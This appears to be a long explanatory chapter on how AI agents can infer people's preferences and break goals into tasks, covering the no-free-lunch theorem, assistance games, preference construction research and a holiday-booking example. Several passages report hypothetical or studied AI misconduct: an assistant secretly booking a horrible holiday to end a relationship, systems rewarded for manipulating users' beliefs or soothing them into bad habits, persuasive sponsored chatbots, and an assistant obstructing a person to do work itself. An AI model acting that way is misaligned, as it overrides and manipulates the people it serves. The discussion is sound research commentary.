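3. A few lines of code turn the policy into an empty explanation. One is the planner that ignores its reward. Another is a perfectly rational person whose only wish is to do exactly what they do, so that declining cake is worth 1 because they decline it and everything else is worth 0. A third person hates doing exactly what they do and always chooses what they hate. These three are about as simple as any explanation can be.
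4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out. This also takes very little code, so the true account of a person and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
5. The account that people would consider reasonable is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how and when the person errs. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that.

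The first four steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though a language could be designed to make any given explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the fifth is a conjecture. One objection is that although a reasonable account of a person is complicated, so is the person's behaviour, and the shortest way to describe everything they do might well be to describe what they want and the mistakes they make. The empty explanations would then have to contain that description, which would make them slightly longer than the reasonable account.

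Even if the objection is right, the reasonable account is only a few symbols shorter than its exact opposite, and the choice of programming language can change the lengths by more than that. An agent shouldn't use so small a difference to decide between serving someone's wishes and thwarting them.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem. He imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The agent's task is to produce any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open. The usual way to improve a model, making its predictions more accurate, can't help here because the predictions are already perfect. An agent with such a table could imitate the family flawlessly, including their habit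 of booking too late. To do better than they would, it has to know which of their habits are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair".

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions did not come from observing behaviour. An agent needs such assumptions too, and it can get them from several sources.

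A program that infers people's goals can include a model of how they make mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again. This lets the program infer a goal even from a plan that fails. Suppose someone buys train tickets to a seaside town and then finds that every holiday rental there is taken. A program that assumes perfect planning would have to find a goal that the tickets alone satisfy, while one that allows for limited foresight can infer that the person wanted a week by the sea.

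Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour works only as well as the assumed errors match the real ones. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Booking a house is closer to driving, though a family's reasons for choosing one can be complicated. Systems can also influence the behaviour they learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the product. Whether one concludes that those buyers got what they wanted or were pushed into a mistake depends on the assumed planner, which is the model of how people turn their wants into actions.

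The agent can also use what people say. A host learns more from "I'd love some, but my doctor would kill me" than from watching a guest decline ten slices of cake. But speaking is behaviour too, so the agent needs a model of when people's reports are honest, mistaken or merely polite. Suppose it thinks a guest is equally likely to want cake or not, and the guest says, "No thanks, I'm full." If it assumes that 80% of guests who don't want cake say this, and 20% of those who do, the chance it gives to this guest wanting some falls from 50% to 20%. If it assumes that good manners require everyone to refuse the first offer, so that both groups say this equally often, the chance stays at 50%.

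The theorem applies to statements as well as actions. The perverse guest from the second row of the table could also say the opposite of what they want, and their words would fit as well as their actions. In practice, every host rules out this guest by assuming that people usually mean what they say about cake, although observation can't prove it. That assumption is weaker where people misjudge themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that even the order of questions can change what people report about their own values.

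A person's reasoning can reveal more about what they want than the choice it led to. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to win him over by flattering him with a loss. Staying in fits both goals, even though one requires her to win the hand and the other requires her to lose it. She wants the money if she worked out the odds from the cards and expected to win, but she wants to win Bob over if she judged from his confidence that he would beat her. An agent can't observe this reasoning directly, but it can ask her why she stayed in, and an answer about the cards would be good evidence that she wants the money.

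Language models offer another source, since they have learned from enormous amounts of text in which people explain themselves and each other. A programmer doesn't have to specify that guests are polite, but a model may also learn people's misconceptions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large set of real human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. Yet the models' inferences about a person from that person's choices closely resembled the ones people draw. So a model may be a good guide to what a human observer would think the family wants, but the observer may be wrong. The models in that study are more than two years old, and newer ones may predict people better.

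### Assistance games

The approaches described so far assume that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this rules out teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the task poorly, because a learner also needs to see where the spare beans are and what to do when the pot has been on the hotplate too long. A more obvious flaw is that a robot that observes people in the morning and adopts their reward will try to get coffee for itself rather than for them.

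Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the situation as a game with two players on the same side, now usually called an assistance game. The person knows what they want, represented by θ. The machine doesn't know θ and starts with probabilities for what it might be. Both players act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Together they try to maximise

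J = E [ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ) ]

At step t, sₜ is the state of the world, hₜ is the person's action and mₜ is the machine's. As before, γ makes later rewards count slightly less, and E is the average over everything uncertain, including θ. The machine always aims to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and it learns about θ to do this better.

The formula contains no bonus for questions, but a machine that maximises J will ask whenever the value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The person now also has a reason to be informative, even at some disadvantage to themselves.

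Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person should choose a slightly worse option to show a robot what they want. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would infer that they care mainly about staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. A person who understands the robot will therefore make one of each, and a robot that takes every action at face value will misread them. Someone planning a holiday might likewise open listings for three very different houses to show an agent the range they'd accept, even if they only intend to book one of them.

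Finding the best pair of strategies is a POMDP, like Boutilier's series of questions, and is just as hard to solve exactly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives fast methods for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly. Over time, these methods guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best joint strategy in hindsight. The paper also proves that no fast method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

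Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to assistance games. To learn anything from an action, the machine needs a model of how a person with a given θ would act, and that model is a planner. The designer has to supply it, and mistakes in it lead to mistakes about θ.

Suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability that the family wants a quiet place and a 50% probability that they want a lively one, and then the family chooses a quiet house over a lively one. If the agent assumes that people pick the kind of house they want 88% of the time, the probability of "quiet" rises to 88%. With the costs used earlier, the agent should ask whenever this probability is between 7% and 93%, so it asks. If it assumes that people are far more consistent, and the product in the noisy-choice formula is 5 instead of 2, the same click raises the probability to 99%. The agent then books the quiet house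 without asking, even if a child made the click and the family wants a lively place.

Assuming too little consistency is also harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated robot learn from demonstrations and varied how rational it assumed its teacher to be. The robot did best at intermediate levels. When it treated the demonstrations as random, it learned nothing. When it assumed perfect behaviour, the teacher had no way to show which reward was right, because many rewards lead to the same perfect route.

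### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers tried assistance games only on problems with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that only they can see, and an assistant in the same world tries to help. Both players gain a point whenever either one places or removes a block correctly, and both lose one for each mistake.

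A standard reinforcement learning method made almost no progress. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to leave building to the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to get in the person's way so that it can do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these estimates to search ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does, and picks one that looks good given its uncertainty. It can dig a foundation early because that requires little knowledge of the house, whereas decorating requires a lot.

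Training took far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people to use instead. Two were trained purely to maximise the reward. They predicted real people's moves badly and built too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real people had built 25%. Three that only imitated recorded players predicted moves well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The best simulations combined imitation with planning. The one they chose had built 75% of the house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. It was based on recordings of only five people playing 18 games.

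With this simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the person's own moves from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper, a method similar to an early stage of chatbot training, built 3%. Real participants then built the same house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

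This is good evidence that an assistant can learn a complicated goal by watching, if it has a decent model of the person. But the participants could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and misplaced blocks were easy to remove. The assistant also couldn't ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by treating each message as a move and rewarding the model for completing a task that only the user knows. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, but they haven't tested it.

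### Guessing goals from a plan

Sometimes an agent knows how a person expects it to do a job but doesn't know the person's whole goal. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The person expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once from their current account and leaves them overdrawn. If it had known which steps the person expected, it might have worked out the unstated part of the goal.

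Their test uses 500 artificial planning problems about tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each problem, the person has two to six goals, and the language model must identify all of them. It is given some of the goals, the plan the person expects, an accurate description of the world, and the person's partly mistaken beliefs about it. The task is difficult because a plan changes many things, and only some of them matter to the person. If a plan ends with a robot holding a block, the person may want the robot to hold it, or may only have needed the block out of the way.

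No model asked a question on its own initiative. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompt told the models to name the goals. In a second round, Sikes and Sreedharan instructed the models to ask, and another language model, which knew the goals, played the person. The table shows how often two models named every goal without adding a false one:

| Problems | Gemma 4, no questions | Gemma 4, after questions | Qwen3.5, no questions | Qwen3.5, after questions |
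|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Without questions, the models were usually wrong, even though they had the complete plan. Questions helped a great deal on the blocks problems, but on the other four kinds of problem they did little for Gemma, and Qwen did worse with them. One reason is that both models named more false goals after the conversation. The share of answers with at least one false goal rose from 11% to 36% for Qwen and from 17% to 33% for Gemma.

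The questions were often sensible. In a rover problem, a model picked out a camera calibration step in the plan and asked whether the person wanted a picture of a particular target. The answers were less reliable. Sometimes the simulated person listed every goal, which left nothing to infer. At other times it made false statements, or replied that there were no goals beyond those on its own list, even though the model asking the question couldn't see that list. These answers may therefore account for some of the decline. Both models are also small enough to run on a single chip, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably infer more from the same plans.

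## When people do not yet know what they want

Boutilier's questions and the assistance games are both designed to find a hidden θ that the person has from the start and that doesn't change during the search. But if the family has never decided whether it wants quiet, there is no θ to find yet, and a question meant to reveal the preference may help create it. Psychologists have found since the late 1960s that this happens often, even with simple choices about money.

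### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets such as this one:

| | If they win | If they lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | $4 (99% chance) | −$1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
| Bigger bet | $16 (33% chance) | −$2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

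After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning each one and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the bigger bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because careless people would also make the reverse mistake, and 83% of the students never did.

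Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight. A later experiment supports this explanation. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were cinema passes and dinners instead of money, presumably because these prizes gave people no dollar figure to start from.

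The students' bets were imaginary, so they may not have tried very hard. But in another experiment, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. When they had chosen the safer bet, they still priced the bigger one higher 56% of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) then moved the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players, including seven dealers, finished a game played with their own money. These players priced the bigger bet higher in 81% of the cases in which they had chosen the safer one.

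In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student chose a safer bet over a bigger one but valued the safer bet at 400 points and the bigger one at 550. Lichtenstein showed him how these answers could lose him money. He would buy the bigger bet for 550, swap it for the safer one, and sell that back for 401. He would then be 149 points poorer and own neither bet, and she could repeat the trades. The student saw the problem and agreed that he might have to change something, but neither a lower price nor the other bet felt right to him, and he kept both answers.

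Economists doubted these results. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit them by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, but the preference reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. A family that books one summer holiday a year has little chance to learn this way.

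The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic argues that people look for a reason when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is a good one, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money.

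An agent could get similarly contradictory answers about the cottage and the resort. A user might favour one when asked which would be better for the children, and the other when asked how much they would pay for each. Prices can help an agent compare how strong a user's wishes are, but asking for a price may also change how much weight the user gives each wish.

Slovic thinks people often form a preference only when asked for one, especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar, and that their answer depends partly on the question. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If a user gives two contradictory answers, an agent can't assume that one of them is the true one, because the user may have had no preference before either question.

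### Which preferences are stable

However, people don't start from nothing every time. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift argue that psychologists have overstated their case by designing experiments to produce surprising reversals. They distinguish between general dispositions, such as a liking for comfort or speed, and preferences about particular features of a product. The dispositions are fairly stable, but people often work out their preferences about features when they see what is available. Someone may always want a fast computer but have no opinion on how many processor cores it should have. Likewise, a father may reliably want to sleep well on holiday but have no settled view on bedrooms that face the sea. Even the students with the bets had a stable preference for more money.

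Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that people construct their preferences when they first encounter a kind of product, and that these preferences settle as they gain experience. They tested this with unpleasant noises, so that participants would have no existing preferences. The noises varied in loudness and length, and 84 students earned points towards their pay for listening. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third chose between pairs in which one noise was clearly the better deal. The fourth faced real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points, and its preferences settled fastest.

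This gives an agent some idea of which answers to rely on. A family that has driven nine hours to the sea before probably knows whether it would do so again, but its view on rocky or sandy coasts may be much less reliable if it has only ever seen sand. But a consistent answer doesn't prove that the preference existed before the question. *Preference construction and preference stability* points out that constructed preferences can also be stable. Someone may use the same reasons each time and reach the same answer.

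Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, apply similar ideas to AI shopping agents. They sort a product's features by what a person needs to form a preference. For some features, such as size or price, a question is enough. For others, people need to see examples, and for a third group they need an explanation, for instance of how two fabrics differ. When 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features, everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature belonged to the same group for everybody, so an agent can't decide in advance which ones to explain.

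The study counted any written answer as a preference, and some of these answers might have changed by the next day. Saracay and colleagues also tested agents on simulated shoppers who could learn what they wanted only through suitable examples and explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 94.3% of choices right when it had all the preferences at the start, but after five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. A target item fixed each simulated shopper's preferences in advance, so agents could not talk it into wanting something else, as they could with a real shopper.

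### Conflict within a person

People can also have conflicting wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had contained salad.

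Their mathematical version concerns someone watching a series of online videos. After each one, an impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, the person keeps watching without thinking about it. Otherwise, a considered self decides. Each video is worth v to the considered self while its interest lasts, and the interest survives each video with probability q. Every video also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The expected number of videos T and the considered self's expected utility S are then

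T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos the person wanted to watch, and the second covers the ones they watched because they couldn't stop. With v = 2 and W = 1, and invented values for the rest, the results are:

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
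| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A company that only counts the videos people watch cannot distinguish the best selection for the user from the worst. If p rises any further, the considered self expects a loss and the person stops visiting. The company in this model wants to make people happy, and its only mistake is to assume that whatever people do is what they want.

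An agent that reads the family's browsing history could make the same mistake if one of them had spent three hours looking at villas with infinity pools. The model also assumes that people's real preferences are the ones they form on reflection. That seems right for watching videos at two in the morning, but less so for a holiday. Someone who planned to visit a museum every day but then feels like staying on the beach may be right to stay.

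In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar loosely describe a person as several parts with different goals, plus an inner process that turns these goals into action. "What the person wants" could mean the outcome of that process, the goals of the parts, or the outcome of a better process. Most proposals for aligning AI with people don't specify which. Kulveit and Hadshar use two stories to show why this matters.

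In one example, someone asks an assistant to help choose a nice destination for a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and decides that they stay in the relationship only because they are afraid of living alone, so it books somewhere horrible to bring about a break-up. In another, someone asks for help being more productive at work, and the assistant makes them care less about their friends, family, sports and art because these were taking up their attention.

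Telling an agent to look for deeper wants makes it more likely to act like the holiday assistant, which goes against the request in order to serve a want it has attributed to the person. Telling it to stick to the request makes it more likely to act like the productivity assistant, which serves the request at the expense of everything else the person cares about. No current agent can simulate years of someone's thoughts, but an agent with access to the family's messages could find a few complaints about one of the four and book a house for only three people.

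### How the question shapes the answer

If people form preferences while answering, whoever designs the questions has some influence over the result, for example through the choice of options. Kivetz and colleagues mention experiments in which an option became more popular once it was the middle one. Suppose the agent shows the family a cottage for 1,800 euros and a house for 2,400. Adding a villa for 3,000 makes the house the middle option, and the family may now prefer it to the cottage, although neither has changed.

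Defaults matter too. A website that plays the next video automatically makes watching the default, and Kleinberg and colleagues expect the effect to depend on what it plays. An agent that adds free cancellation unless the family objects probably helps them. If it adds a hire car in the same way, they may pay for something they never considered.

Recent experiments with language models give mixed evidence on how strong such influence is. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested four chat versions, ranging from one that only listed sponsored products first to one that actively promoted them. One in five products was sponsored, so random choices would have favored a sponsored product 20% of the time. Participants chose sponsored products more often than that in all four versions. When sponsored products were only listed first, the rate was 26.8%, which was not clearly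 different from the rate on an ordinary search page, so order alone had little effect. More worryingly, when participants could later exchange their product for cash, those whom the model had actively persuaded kept theirs as often as everyone else. A company that checked only whether customers kept their choices would not have noticed the persuasion.

Influence can also affect what people want from AI itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Emotional support from AI shifted their preferences even when they had not chosen it. However, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed behaviour when real money was at stake. Three groups of up to 150 people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria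 charity. One group first talked to ChatGPT-5.5, one to another person and one to nobody. People may have firmer views about giving to charity than about products they have just seen, which would fit Hoeffler and Ariely's account.

Even weak influence becomes a problem if training rewards it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

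A second example shows the cause more clearly. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system's reward is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him yields a positive total over any period longer than two steps.

Developers could instead score everything by what Bob wanted at the start, which removes the reward for changing him. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies then, the system would keep showing them to him indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the usual ways of training chatbots, which rely on a snapshot of people's preferences and don't update it as people change.

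We also can't tell from the ratings which changes are bad. If Bob had come to love swimming lessons he hated at first, rather than conspiracy theories, the ratings could be identical and most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change. Each one either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system couldn't act in many situations. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without solving this problem.

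A travel agent that learns from customers' ratings has the same incentive. A 400-room resort is easier to book than a quiet cottage in July, so the agent could easily get good ratings by nudging families towards resorts.

### Three standards for what someone really wants

An agent needs a standard for deciding which of a person's wants to serve. That standard could be the person's stated request, what they would endorse on reflection, or what a good assistant ought to do.

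Following the stated request lets people check the result against what they asked for, complain if it doesn't match, and keep the decision in their own hands. An assistant that did this would never have booked the horrible holiday. But what people request may depend on how they are asked, and their requests can contradict each other, as Alice's did. A reader of Kulveit and Hadshar's post suggested that AI should just do what people say and avoid causing damage. The reply was that working out what someone said already takes a complex model of what they meant, and that a strict ban on damage could mean doing nothing.

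Reflection is a better guide when a request rests on a mistake. If the family asks for a house on a beach that disappears at high tide, they would presumably change their minds once they knew. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider systems that aim for what people would want if they were better informed or had thought harder. They mainly object that people's values can change without becoming better informed. Someone who takes up a new way of life may want different things from before, and neither set of wishes is the correct one. Kulveit and Hadshar add that reflection may have many possible end points. In practice, nobody can check an agent's claims about what a person would think after years of reflection, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour can't settle the matter either.

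Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the third standard. They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which for a general assistant would be those of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows for certain what someone wants, or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When options are too different to compare, it stays neutral and helps the person make an informed choice. It lets people's values change but doesn't manipulate them, and respects the interests of others.

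This standard is useful because it gives the agent something to do when the person has no settled preference. The agent could remind Alice of her earlier request and the reason for it, then let her decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do something similar. The people who rate chatbots' answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, rather than saying what they personally want.

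The main objection is that somebody has to write the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide them collectively, but in the meantime a travel company could decide that a good assistant always mentions its partner hotels. The agent also can't choose a house from such norms alone, so it still has to learn about the family.

Each of the three standards is most useful for a different part of the job. The role can govern how the agent behaves, and the request can limit what it does without asking. A guess about what the family would want on reflection is a good reason to tell them about the tide, but not to secretly book a different beach.

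Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list travel planning among the narrow tasks in which people can usually weigh one value against another, so a single score represents their preferences well enough. That is reasonable for a couple returning to a coast they know, but less convincing for four people going somewhere new, especially when only one of them answers the questions.

### Designing for unsettled preferences

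Concrete examples help people who, like Sun's travellers, recognise what they want only when they see it. The writing tool *DimSteer* (2026) shows users ways a text could vary, such as being warmer or more direct, so they don't have to think of these themselves. A travel agent could do the same with three houses that differ in noise, price and distance from the beach. Judging by Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment, choosing between the houses should involve real trade-offs, since easy choices do less to settle people's preferences.

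The agent's choice of options will influence the family, so it should let them reject all three and should change the order if it shows the options again. For important decisions, it can ask in two ways, such as which option the family would choose and how much they would pay for each. If they choose the cottage but would pay more for the resort, the agent should point out the contradiction instead of averaging the answers.

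An early draft works in a similar way for whole plans. People often state requirements only after seeing a draft, as users of a spreadsheet agent did. A rough outline of the week, with places and travel times, is quick to produce and easy to discard. It is useful partly because nothing has been booked yet, since a family that has paid a deposit has a reason to convince itself that it likes the house.

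*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) comes from a project that helped people describe the social media feed they wanted. Participants often worked out their own views by adopting, editing or rejecting the system's suggestions. The paper recommends letting users revise earlier answers and compare alternatives before the system does anything costly. It also recommends letting users mark an answer as tentative, low-priority or "not sure", and having the system treat such answers differently. A tentative answer might justify a free hold on a house, but not a deposit.

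The record of the goal should include reasons as well as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people derive their preferences from reasons and values, and that an agent has to understand these to predict what someone will think of a new option. An agent that reads "quiet, because the youngest wakes easily" can infer that a house on a busy street might do if the child's bedroom faces the garden. It couldn't infer this from "quiet: 0.8" alone.

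It also helps if the agent records which preferences the family brought up and which appeared only after its own suggestions, so that it can show them how the goal has changed since their first request. They might see that they started with a quiet village and are now about to book a resort, and can then decide whether they are happy with the change.

The way an agent asks questions may also need to change over time. Participants in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) began to develop preferences about this as they gained experience with the system. Only three of them took part in the longer trial, for at least six sessions each, so it's too early to say which styles of questioning people settle on.

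## Breaking an end state into tasks

An agent may be unable to act directly on even a careful record of what the family wants, because no tool can arrange "a week by the sea" in one step. The agent can search, compare, fill in forms and pay, so it has to break the end state into subtasks roughly the size of those actions.

For each subtask, the agent needs to know the inputs, the expected result and the dependencies, meaning the other subtasks that must finish first. Finding a house, for example, takes dates, a region and a price limit as inputs and should produce a shortlist. It depends on whichever subtasks settle those inputs.

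If we draw an arrow from each subtask to the ones that wait for it, we get a graph. The graph can't contain a cycle, because two subtasks that wait for each other would never start. Without cycles, we can always order the subtasks so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Subtasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for small language models that breaks complex requests into subtasks. The system first scores a request's complexity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as its length, the number of separate requirements and the tools it seems to need. A single agent handles simple requests. For complex ones, the system produces a list of subtasks and a graph of their dependencies, then runs each subtask after the ones it depends on.

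### Two classical methods

Long before language models existed, researchers wrote planning programs that worked back from the goal. Suppose the end state consists of three facts: the family has a house for a week in July, everyone has a way to get there, and the total is at most 3,000 euros. Such a planner looks for an action that would make one of these facts true. Paying a deposit would secure a house, but only if the agent has chosen one, the house is available and the price fits the budget. Any condition that isn't yet met becomes a new goal, and the planner repeats the search until it reaches conditions that are already met.

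The planner also checks whether one action prevents another. If it buys train tickets for 900 euros, it can no longer afford a house for 2,300, so it has to decide how much to spend on each before paying for either.

Every action in such a plan serves a purpose. But the planner needs a complete description of what each action requires and changes, and it plans only for the facts in the goal. For example, it won't plan for a quiet house unless quiet is specified.

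A hierarchical task network starts with a task instead of a set of facts. The planner has a library of methods, each describing how to split one kind of task into smaller ones and when to do so. "Arrange somewhere to stay" might have one method for renting a house and another for booking a hotel. The renting method might split the task into making a shortlist, reading the cancellation terms and reserving. The planner keeps splitting tasks until only actions it can carry out are left, and tries another method if one fails.

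The library can contain experience that the customer lacks. If a travel agent has written "read the cancellation terms" into the method, the planner will read them even though the family never mentioned cancelling. But somebody has to write all the methods, and choosing between them can also decide something the family cares about, such as whether they cook for themselves.

### How a language model does it

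A language model can split up a task without a library of methods because it has learned from text about how people do things. It works rather like a hierarchical task network whose methods nobody has written down or checked. A step may therefore depend on a condition that doesn't hold, such as being able to take a direct train that stopped running years ago.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compares plans that models wrote for web tasks in ordinary language with plans they wrote in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), an older notation that gives each step explicit conditions and effects. The PDDL plans were shorter, averaging 4.4 steps instead of 5.5, and a smaller share of their steps matched nothing in a reference plan based on experts' annotations (15.4% instead of 29.4%).

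A model can write the full plan first or plan as it goes. A full plan lets the user review and edit the steps before the agent acts, but it relies on guesses about what the agent will find. An agent that plans as it goes chooses one action, looks at the result and then chooses the next. This approach, often called ReAct, handles surprises better, but the agent may lose track of the overall goal and, for example, buy a cheap train ticket just because it found one. Many systems therefore write a plan first and revise it as they go.

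### The holiday in eight subtasks

An agent might break the request "Book a week by the sea for the four of us in July, under 3,000 euros" into the following subtasks. A subtask's inputs can come from the request, the agent's record of the family's preferences, or the results of the subtasks it depends on.

| Subtask | Waits for | Expected result | What it settles that the user never said |
|---|---|---|---|
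| Choose the week | Nothing | Arrival and departure dates | Whose calendar matters most |
| Set the range | Nothing | A list of coasts within reach | Car or train, and the longest acceptable journey |
| Divide the budget | Set the range | Price limits for house and journey | Whether the 3,000 euros cover travel and meals |
| Find houses | Choose the week, set the range, divide the budget | A shortlist of five | A house instead of a hotel, how close "by the sea" is, how quiet, who shares a room |
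| Plan the journeys | Choose the week, find houses | Times and fares for each house | How early they will leave and how often they will change trains |
| Pick a house | Find houses, plan the journeys | One house with its journey | How much extra travel a better house is worth |
| Reserve the house | Pick a house | A confirmed booking | Whether the agent may pay, and on what cancellation terms |
| Book the journey | Reserve the house | Travel arrangements for four | Whether to pay more for refundable tickets |

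The agent can choose the week and set the range at the same time. It divides the budget after setting the range, because a long journey leaves less money for the house. It then searches for houses, looks up the journey to each one, and compares each house together with its journey, since a cheap house may be expensive to reach. It reserves the house before buying the tickets, so the family doesn't end up with tickets to a town where it has nowhere to stay.

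The last column lists unstated choices, which are decisions the agent makes itself because the request left them open. Every subtask has at least one, even those that look like routine paperwork.

The best week and the available houses depend on each other, so an accurate task graph would contain a cycle. This plan breaks the cycle by fixing the week first. The agent could instead search all of July and let the best house decide the dates. That would probably suit a family with a free month better, but it wouldn't work for parents who have already booked their leave.

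### How misreadings add up

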